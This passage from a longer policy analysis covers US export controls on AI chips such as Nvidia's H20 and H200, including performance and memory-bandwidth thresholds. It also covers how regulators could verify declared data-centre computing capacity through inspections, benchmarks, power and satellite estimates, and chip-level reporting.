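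Patel and colleagues reported that the H20 was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. Its extra memory bandwidth accounts for almost all of the difference. In the example with a 70-billion-parameter model, the H20 could produce 57 tokens per second for one user, compared with 48 for the H100.

That advantage disappears when a chip generates many short answers at once. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous answers, when it produces a total of 2,100 tokens per second. The H100 overtakes it at about 45 answers, and its throughput keeps rising until about 295, when it produces 14,000 tokens per second.

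The H20 is much slower at training, but still usable. The Institute for Progress estimated that 2,700 H20s would have needed four to nine months to train Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Four months would require 90 per cent utilisation, which is well above anything developers have reported for a full run, so nine months is more realistic.

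Published comparisons of the H20 also show why it matters which peak people use. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the H200's computing performance at 13 times the H20's, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts it at over six times. TechInsights divided the H200's sparse 8-bit peak (3,958 trillion operations per second) by the H20's dense one (296 trillion). With dense figures for both chips, the ratio is 6.7. Tom's Hardware describes the H20 as up to 6.69 times slower than the H100 "in AI workloads", but this is exactly the ratio of their dense peaks, so it was probably calculated from them and not measured in a test.

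### From the H20 licence to the memory limit

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, although the chip was still below the published thresholds. The government imposed the requirement by informing companies individually. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

Intel reportedly told its customers that the new requirement covered AI chips with any of the following, according to TrendForce:

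- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth;
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth;
- 1,700 GB/s of the two combined.

If the same limits applied to Nvidia, the H20 was restricted because of its memory bandwidth, which at 4,000 GB/s is almost three times the limit. Its links and server connection total about 1,030 GB/s, just under the limit for input and output.

The Institute for Progress had called for a halt to H20 exports on different grounds. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips, and US rules already prohibited unlicensed exports for use in a Chinese supercomputer. The institute calculated that 2,700 H20s would reach the supercomputer threshold of 200 petaflops at 32 bits, so the buyers would have to spread their order over almost 500 clusters to stay below it. This calculation treats the shortened TF32 format as 32-bit arithmetic, which is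 doubtful. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the threshold is about 4,500 chips, but the buyers would still have needed nearly 300 clusters, so it was reasonable for the institute to suspect that some of the chips would go into a supercomputer.

In July 2025 the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, according to Fortune (2025), and it granted licences in August. Nvidia had earned only about $60 million under those licences by its next annual filing. Chinese regulators had meanwhile banned H20 imports, apparently to promote domestic chips.

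In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200, in return for a 25 per cent payment to the United States. BIS implemented this in its January 2026 rule. To qualify for the more lenient review, a chip must meet the 21,000 TPP limit and also have a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is a computer's ordinary working memory and includes high-bandwidth memory.

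To calculate the total, an exporter adds up the bandwidth between the chip and all its memory, inside the package or outside:

| Chip | Calculation | Total DRAM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 6 stacks × 800 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| MI325X | 8 stacks × 750 GB/s | 6,000 GB/s |
| Hypothetical H200 with extra memory outside the package | 6 × 800 + 1,800 | 6,600 GB/s |

The hypothetical chip would fail the test, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by moving memory out of the package. If a chip reaches some memory through its links to other devices, the exporter must count that bandwidth as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth.

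The Bureau of Industry and Security did not explain why it set the memory bandwidth limit at 6,500 GB/s. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes the rule as narrowly tailored to the H200 and MI325X. The rule's two limits fit that description, since the MI325X is just below both and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 8,000 GB/s, are well above the bandwidth limit.

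The memory limit affects only how BIS reviews applications for chips that already need a licence. A new chip with the H20's TPP and density but twice its memory bandwidth would still be outside entry 3A090, so the government would have to restrict it some other way, as it did with the H20.

ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that by 11 May 2026, BIS had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had requested. Approval did not always lead to a sale, and Covington (2026) noted in January that China had discouraged H200 imports.

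Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200, in the third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November that it had since stopped shipping them. Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". US policy has moved from blocking the H20 to approving the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic throughput and 20 per cent more memory bandwidth, although Nvidia now ships few or none to China.

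### Does arithmetic matter less now?

The Institute for Progress argued in *The H20 Problem* that export controls dated from a time when inference (running finished models) played little part in developing new ones. Developers now use inference to generate training data and in reinforcement learning, and reasoning models produce long chains of text before they answer. All this depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

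There is little good evidence on how much computing power goes to inference. The institute cites analysts who forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much as training by 2026. Nvidia wrote in its *2026 Annual Report* that inference "is driving cloud demand", but it has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the chips. The last stages of EngGPT2's training made poor use of its chips' arithmetic capacity, but they were too short to settle the question for reinforcement learning.

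The technical argument is stronger. Batching many answers lets a chip reuse the model's parameters, but for each answer it must also reread stored results for all the earlier text, and users cannot share that reading. Suppose a server with eight chips writes 100 answers at once with a model shaped like Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and each answer already has 32,000 tokens of text behind it. At 8 bits, the stored results take up about 524 gigabytes and the parameters another 70. For each new set of 100 tokens, the limits are:

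| | Eight H100s | Eight H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Reading memory | 22 milliseconds | 19 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic | 1.4 milliseconds | 9.5 milliseconds |

The H20s are still faster, even with 100 answers, because memory limits the speed of both servers. But with very short texts, the H100s would need about 2.6 milliseconds for each set of 100 tokens, compared with 5.9 for the H20s. Longer reasoning therefore makes TPP a worse guide to a chip's usefulness.

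TPP is also a poor guide to which chip is better value for a particular job. The TPP of Nvidia's B300 is almost four times that of the older H200, but the Institute for Progress found in a December 2025 report that, per dollar, the H200 offered about as much memory bandwidth and 70 per cent as much 8-bit arithmetic. It estimated that Blackwell chips had little or no price advantage for many inference jobs, but up to a fivefold advantage for the jobs that suited them best.

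Arithmetic speed still largely determines how fast a cluster can pre-train a large model or read long prompts. Memory bandwidth also usually rises with peak throughput across chip generations. The H20 broke that pattern because Nvidia designed it to stay below limits on arithmetic speed. The criticism therefore matters more for export controls, which give sellers a reason to build such chips, than for a domestic reporting rule, where companies mostly buy standard ones.

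### The case against adding parameters

Each added parameter gives exporters more to calculate and dispute. After the 2022 rule, one commenter told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and another argued that simpler controls would work better. A third asked how to calculate the transfer rate. BIS disagreed that the rule was so hard to understand, but it simplified the calculations.

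Manufacturers also design chips to fit whatever BIS measures. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fit the transfer-rate limit, and the H20 to fit the limits on TPP and density. A rule with only one parameter would not prevent this, since a company could build a chip just below the limit. How a rule combines its parameters matters more than how many it has. In 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both the performance and transfer-rate limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by reducing only the transfer rate. Under the reported limits of April 2025, exceeding any one was enough, so a company would have to reduce both memory bandwidth and transfer rate, which would make the chip much less useful.

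The Institute for Progress suggested two ways to control chips like the H20. BIS could add memory bandwidth to the export thresholds, or restrict any data-centre AI chip packaged with memory that already needs a licence when sold separately. The second option is easier to apply because it reuses an existing definition, but the first would let BIS adjust the limit as chips improve. If BIS wants to control inference as well as training, the H20 is a good reason to add a bandwidth threshold, despite the extra calculation.

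### What a cluster reporting rule would need

A cluster rule does not need a performance density measure because it adds up the speeds of all the chips in a network. An owner who replaced one large chip with ten small ones of the same combined speed would report the same total.

The 2024 proposal uses a network speed test only to decide which machines belong together, so the cluster owner does not have to calculate a transfer rate for each chip. The limit of 300 gigabits per second applies to links between machines and is far below the speed of the links between chips inside a server. For example, the H20's links to other chips carry 900 gigabytes per second. Since a byte is eight bits, that equals 7,200 gigabits per second, or 3,600 in each direction.

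Whether the rule needs memory bandwidth depends on what the government wants to know. Consider a cluster of 100,000 H20s and one of 101,000 H100s:

| | 100,000 H20s | 101,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit peak (operations per second) | 1.5 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| Total memory bandwidth (bytes per second) | 4.0 × 10^17 | 3.4 × 10^17 |

The H20 cluster has about a seventh of the peak throughput and would be far below the reporting threshold, but it could generate more text for many kinds of work. Peak throughput would be enough if the government wanted only to find clusters that could train the largest models. To learn about capacity for inference and reinforcement learning too, it could ask owners who already have to report to state their total memory bandwidth, which they could calculate from the same datasheets. But to find clusters like the H20 one, the government would need a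 second threshold based on memory.

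## Checking a declared capacity

Suppose a company declares that a site has 60,000 H100s, with a combined dense 16-bit peak of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second. An auditor can redo the multiplication in seconds, but it is harder to confirm what type of chip the site contains, how fast each one could run, how many there are, how the company has connected them and who controls them.

| Claim | Best evidence | Main cost | Error that remains |
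|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Serial numbers and purchase records | Access to the site | Small after an inspection, large without one |
| Peak per chip | Manufacturer's datasheet or a laboratory test | Almost nothing if the datasheet is public | A few per cent, once the rule fixes the precision |
| Number of chips | A count on site | Inspectors' time | A few per cent after a count, a factor of two or more from outside |
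| Connections | Network plans and equipment settings | An engineer's time and access to confidential documents | Small with the plans, unknown from outside |
| Control | Contracts and customer records | Legal work, often in several countries | Hidden owners or tenants |

The errors in the table are rough judgements. The peak per chip is usually the easiest part to check, since BIS already uses the manufacturer's highest claim in its export controls. A mistake about the type of chip causes a larger error. If the 60,000 chips were Blackwell Ultras, the site's 16-bit peak would be 1.5 × 10^20, two and a half times the declared figure and above the proposed reporting threshold.

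### Sales records and inspections

Manufacturers know how many chips they have sold and to whom, and customs officers record what crosses a border. Companies and governments already keep these records, so using them takes little extra work. A regulator could compare an owner's invoices with the manufacturer's deliveries and quickly find a large discrepancy.

The records become less reliable as chips change hands. A letter from the Office of Rep. Amo, a member of the US House of Representatives, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. If they were all H100s, the low figure would be a tenth of the number needed for a reportable cluster under the 2024 proposal, and the high figure would be enough for several clusters.

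A purchase record also gives the buyer's name but may not show who controls the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses.

An inspection gives much better evidence of what a site contains. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start inspecting data centres immediately. Under their proposal, inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none left the building. At eight chips per server, 60,000 H100s fill 7,500 servers, so inspectors could count the servers and open a random sample. They could also check serial numbers against the manufacturer's sales list to find out if an owner had declared the same chip at two sites.

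Inspectors can still make mistakes or be deceived. Fortune (2026) reported that US prosecutors allege the defendants in one smuggling case misled Commerce Department auditors about the servers in a warehouse. Inspectors who switch on some of the servers and test them will learn more than those who only look at them.

The other limit is staff. BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). It asked for another 40 in its budget request for the 2027 financial year, Mondaq reports. These officers have to check exported goods of every kind in many countries. A domestic cluster rule would need far fewer inspectors, because BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds.

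### Upper and lower bounds

A supervised benchmark can prove that a chip is at least as fast as the owner says, but it cannot rule out that the chip is faster. Suppose an inspector asks the owner to multiply two dense 16-bit matrices, each with 16,384 rows and columns. This takes 2 × 16,384³ operations, or about 8.8 trillion. If the chip finishes in 12 milliseconds, it has performed 733 trillion operations per second, so its peak is at least that high.

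The chip in this example could be an H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, or a faster chip with poorly tuned software or a reduced clock speed. Its TPP is at least 733 × 16, or about 11,700, so it exceeds the 4,800 threshold for export controls. The test can't prove that the chip is below the 21,000 limit for the more lenient review of exports to China.

The inspector also has to supply matrices without a pattern of zeros that would let the chip skip operations, and check some of the answers. Otherwise the measured throughput might include operations the chip never performed.

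Testing the whole cluster gives a looser lower bound but also provides evidence that the network lets the chips work together. If all 60,000 H100s train one model at 40 per cent of their dense peak, the cluster's peak is at least 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a one-hour test would cost the owner $120,000 in lost use.

An upper bound has to come from evidence about the hardware. If an inspector has seen the whole site and counted 60,000 H100s, the site's dense 16-bit peak is at most 5.9 × 10^19. From the count and the benchmark together, the peak is between 2.4 × 10^19 and 5.9 × 10^19, so the site is below the proposed threshold at that precision.

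A site's electrical capacity can suggest an upper bound on its computing capacity without a count of its chips, because the site cannot run more chips at full power than its supply allows. The estimate may be too low, because operators can run chips below their rated power and so may install somewhat more of them, and a newer type of chip may perform more operations per watt than the analyst assumed.

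| Method | What it shows about the peak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | Roughly how many chips the owner received | Chips move after the sale |
| Inspection and serial numbers | A close estimate, and an upper bound if inspectors see everything | Needs access and trained staff |
| Supervised benchmark | A lower bound | A low score may only reflect slow software |
| Power and cooling capacity | A rough upper bound | Depends on the type of chip |
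| Satellite images | A rough range | Cannot show the chips, the network or the users |
| Reports built into chips | Possibly the type, number and approximate location | Current chips may not be secure enough |

### A peak estimated from electrical capacity

Epoch AI estimates the computing power of large data centres from public evidence. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation starts with IT power, which is the power available to computers and network equipment, excluding cooling and lighting. The ratio of a site's total power to its IT power is its power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. The steps are:

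1. IT power = total facility power ÷ peak PUE
2. number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)
3. dense peak = number of chips × dense peak per chip

The overhead covers everything else that draws IT power, such as general-purpose processors, memory and network switches. Epoch AI uses 1.74 for many servers, based on a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the figure may be higher for older machines. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, 1.82 times as much as the chips alone. Adding Epoch AI's 14 per cent for equipment outside the servers brings the overhead to 2.08.

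A hypothetical site has a permit for 100 megawatts (MW) of total power. An analyst does not know whether it contains H100s, rated at 700 watts each, or Blackwell Ultras, rated at up to 1,400 watts each.

| Assumption or result | Case with the lowest peak | Case with the highest peak |
|---|---|---|
| Peak PUE | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| IT power | 71 MW | 83 MW |
| Type of chip | H100 | Blackwell Ultra |
| Overhead | 2.08 | 1.74 |
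| Power per chip, with overhead | 1,456 watts | 2,436 watts |
| Number of chips | 49,100 | 34,200 |
| Dense 16-bit peak (operations per second) | 4.9 × 10^19 | 8.6 × 10^19 |

Both cases assume the site is full of AI chips. A half-empty building would have half the peak, so the lower figure is less certain than the upper one.

Without a permit, the analyst would have to estimate the power from cooling equipment in a satellite image, and the range would be wider. Epoch AI believes that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that cooling capacity could differ from Epoch's model by up to a factor of two, although Epoch has not seen errors that large. If the analyst estimated 77 MW of IT power, the true value would usually be between 55 and 108 MW, but in extreme cases it could be as low as about 38 MW or as high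 as about 154 MW.

| What the analyst knows | Dense 16-bit peak (operations per second) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Permit, and the chips are H100s | 4.9 × 10^19 to 6.8 × 10^19 | 1.4 |
| Permit, but either type of chip is possible | 4.9 × 10^19 to 8.6 × 10^19 | 1.8 |
| Cooling equipment only, usual error | 3.7 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^20 | 3 |
| Cooling equipment only, extreme error | 2.6 × 10^19 to 1.6 × 10^20 | 6 |

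At 16 bits, the permit is enough to place this site below 10^20, but the cooling equipment is not. At 8 bits every figure doubles, so all four ranges include the threshold. For Blackwell Ultras, the sixfold gap between 16 and 4 bits is as large as the range in the last row, so a clearer definition of precision would help an auditor as much as a far better satellite image.

An analyst who has an electricity bill instead of a permit must also estimate capacity from average consumption. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. A site that draws 70 MW on average could have a capacity of 88 to 117 MW.

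Epoch AI reports the dense 8-bit peak, halving Nvidia's advertised figure where necessary to remove sparsity. It explains that, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity. This offers some independent support for the dense figure in BIS's proposal.

### How reliable are satellite estimates?

Large AI data centres are hard to hide from a satellite because they need so much cooling. Analysts look for backup generators, an electrical substation and rows of fans on or around the building. Epoch AI measures the cooling units, counts their fans and converts the result to megawatts with a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products.

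One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and every fan is 5.5 metres across. A model based on these figures gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. This was within 1 per cent of the capacity implied by a permit, which listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, equivalent to about 212 MW.

The method has also produced a large error. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because Epoch AI had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although each can house tens of thousands of chips. Permits can also mislead, because the capacity of the backup generators often matches a site's peak power but is increasingly often much lower at the largest sites.

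Several independent sources make an estimate more reliable. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six, which put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. An auditor should check that the sources really are independent. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives the site's capital cost as $9.0 billion, but that figure is the site's IT power multiplied by a standard cost per watt, so it can't confirm the power estimate.

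A power estimate can also help determine whether a site exceeds a reporting threshold. The Omaha page lists 237 MW of IT power for the whole site and computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s. That is a dense peak of about 3.9 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, and about half that at 16. Even if the true capacity were lower by a factor of 1.4, the 16-bit peak would be 1.4 × 10^20, and the site would have been reportable under the 2024 proposal if all its machines were in one cluster.

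Epoch AI expects the site's IT power to grow by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, but its computing capacity to grow by a factor of 4.5, because newer chips perform more computation per watt. An upper bound based on power therefore goes out of date quickly. A regulator who still assumed the older chips in 2028 would underestimate the site's peak by a factor of almost three.

Satellite images are better for checking a site that someone has declared than for proving that there are no others. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. An owner may also find it hard to challenge an estimate in detail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI has published its method without explaining exactly how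 to analyse the images.

### The laboratory test for exports to China

BIS's January 2026 rule appears to contain the only legal requirement for an independent test of an AI chip's claimed performance. An exporter who wants the more lenient review for sales to China or Macau must have a laboratory check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set these conditions for the laboratory:

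- It must have its headquarters in the United States and carry out the tests there.
- No company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, may control it.
- It must have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the transaction, and may earn only its testing fee.
- It must have the expertise to check the exporter's technical claims.

The laboratory has to confirm the chip's TPP, total memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package. The exporter also has to declare the chip's power consumption, but BIS does not require the laboratory to confirm it.

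The laboratory may test a representative sample and chooses the chips itself, which prevents the exporter from handing over a few favourable ones. BIS did not specify a sample size. If 1 per cent of the chips in a shipment were faster than declared, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95 per cent of the time.

BIS did not specify a test method or a margin of error. The laboratory must confirm that the figures are "at or below" those in the licence application. A speed test alone cannot confirm this for TPP because it gives only a lower bound, so the laboratory would also have to calculate the peak from the chip's hardware and highest clock speed. A small error would not matter for the H200, which is well below the 21,000 limit, but the MI325X is so close to the limit that most speed tests could not measure the difference.

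After the tests, the laboratory certifies the results to the exporter, which submits the certificate to BIS. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use it then lose access to the more lenient review until they find another laboratory. BIS also said it would routinely check exporters' certifications by any method it considered appropriate.

It is less clear whether the laboratory must test security. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its announcement of the rule that the testing would verify a product's "performance and security". All four figures in the rule concern performance, but the rule also refers more generally to the chip's "technical capabilities and functions".

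The requirement also allows the government to collect a 25 per cent tariff on Nvidia's chips (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*), which may have been part of its purpose. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States for testing. An exporter cannot avoid the detour by shipping directly, because exports from abroad don't qualify for the more lenient review (Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues, 2026).

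Neither BIS nor the exporters appear to have published any test results, and there may be few to publish. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

Public criticism has concerned the licences rather than the tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report by The Information that Kessler pressed staff to approve exports quickly, sometimes over other departments' objections. A laboratory test confirms what the chip can do before it leaves the country, but it does not protect against a poor choice of customer. Tang and Tran consider the conditions on the chip's later use difficult to audit once it is in China.

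### Self-reporting under the 2024 proposal

BIS planned to rely mainly on owners' reports for its cluster rule. An owner would email a notification by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October, and BIS would reply with questions. The owner would then have 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, BIS would require a corrected version within 14 days, and it could also ask for clarifications within seven days.

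The Federal Register notice lists the topics that BIS's questions had to address. All of them concern AI models, and they include the protection of a model's weights and the results of safety tests. BIS could have added other topics, and would presumably have asked for each cluster's location and total computing power, because the executive order required owners to report both. To check the total, it would also have needed a breakdown by type of chip and precision.

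BIS did not propose routine inspections or independent tests, but it could draw on the Defense Production Act, which authorises the government to issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's records, "premises or property". An owner considering a false figure would have had to consider that the company might be inspected, although BIS did not say when it would inspect or how inspectors would check a cluster.

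Relying on self-reporting was reasonable for a survey. The proposal did not limit cluster size, so owners had little to gain from understating it except avoiding the paperwork. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if 15 companies reported. Self-reporting would be much weaker evidence under a rule that capped computing power or required a licence, because a false figure could then be worth a lot of money.

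BIS would have kept the reports confidential, as the statute requires. The government could have compared a declaration with Epoch AI's public estimate for the same site, but Epoch AI and other outsiders could not have used the declaration to correct their estimates.

### Reports built into chips

A chip could in principle identify itself by signing messages with a secret digital key stored on it. Trusted servers in several places could estimate its location from how long it takes to reply, since a signal needs more time to travel further. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake these replies.

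Tang and Tran report that Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but it seems to work only on Blackwell chips. Early versions of such systems are accurate to within a few hundred miles. That is too coarse to show whether two chips are in the same building, but it could help inspectors decide where to look first.

Dunlap, a former BIS agent, told *Export Compliance Daily* (2025) that he doubted companies were ready to build such features into their chips. He expected many false alarms, each of which BIS would have to investigate. "Traceability is probably more realistic," he said, and he thought BIS would do more good by spending money on checking how buyers use their chips and following shipments through the supply chain.

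*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. It concludes that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' security features several times. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

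### Can governments verify compute agreements?

Most research on verification deals with a harder problem than checking a declared peak. Governments that agreed to limit AI training would want to know how the others were using their chips and whether they had any undeclared ones.

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic in the long run. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

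- security features in the chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors such as power meters;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Each of the six methods could detect violations without the others, so a state would have to defeat all six to hide a violation. But states could probably get around the methods based on chips and external devices until engineers have solved many problems. The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty.

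Scher and Thiergart also think verification of many agreements is probably feasible, even if governments need it soon. Most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of further research, but they think physical access can often replace missing technology. This would take considerable political will.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025, is more cautious about monitoring from outside. It says that a data centre's power draw, heat and network traffic give "some clues" about its activity, but that reasonable assurance would probably call for some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms in the chips and on-site inspectors. It also notes that governments already monitor some private businesses continuously. American slaughterhouses, for example, cannot operate unless government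 inspectors are present.

The sceptics are more convincing about reports from chips, at least for now. Their objections apply less to checking declared capacity, because inspectors can count chips and read datasheets without new technology. The main obstacle is access, which a government can require at home but has to negotiate abroad.

### Chips without a public datasheet

Some companies design chips for their own data centres and may not publish the chips' peak throughput. Suppose such a chip has a rated power of 1,000 watts and reaches 1,100 trillion operations per second in a supervised 16-bit test. If it is no more efficient than a Blackwell Ultra, which has a peak of about 1.8 trillion operations per second per watt, its peak is at most about 1,800 trillion. Its TPP is therefore between 17,600 and 28,600.

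That range is useful for estimating the size of a cluster but not for deciding whether the chip is below 21,000 TPP. For that, the regulator would need the designer's documents, from which it could calculate the peak as it would for any other chip. The assumption about efficiency also becomes less reliable over time, since a new design may be more efficient than anything on the market.

### Shared clouds and several sites

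Sharing a cluster doesn't change its theoretical peak, but it makes control much harder to establish. Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a data centre or how much of it they use, because the rental agreements are secret. For example, it describes Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative. The cloud company has better evidence because it meters each customer's use for billing, but the customer it bills may be an intermediary.

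Training that spans several sites creates a similar problem for the count. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for data centres, partly because better training methods may let many sites train a model together. They suggest that a regulator concerned about determined states might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. If those chips were H100s, the site would have about a twentieth of the peak throughput in BIS's cluster proposal.

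Several members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran's institute thought that if a job could run on ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower, which could subject universities and small companies to closer checks. Other members replied that even the lower threshold would mostly affect very expensive clusters, because typical research uses far less computing power.

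For a cluster test like the one BIS proposed, the auditor also has to know the speed of the links between sites. Satellite images can't show this, so the evidence has to come from network plans or an equipment inspection. Scher and Thiergart describe a related method that limits how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. A group of 128, for instance, could have fast internal links but only a slow connection to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, but it would be inefficient at training a model together with other groups. An owner could use such a limit to show that two groups of machines are separate clusters.

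### Commercial secrecy

Owners have legitimate reasons to keep chip counts, network designs and customer lists from competitors. A regulator can reduce the risk of disclosure by collecting less information. To decide whether a cluster exceeds 10^20 operations per second, it needs the number and type of chips and the speed of the links between machines, but not the models or data stored on the cluster. Inspectors could examine the network plans on site and take away only the result.

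Baker and colleagues describe a technical version of this for more sensitive information. It uses a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only its output, which could be as brief as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to evaluate AI models without exposing them. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, so an owner with valuable secrets might still prefer a human inspector.
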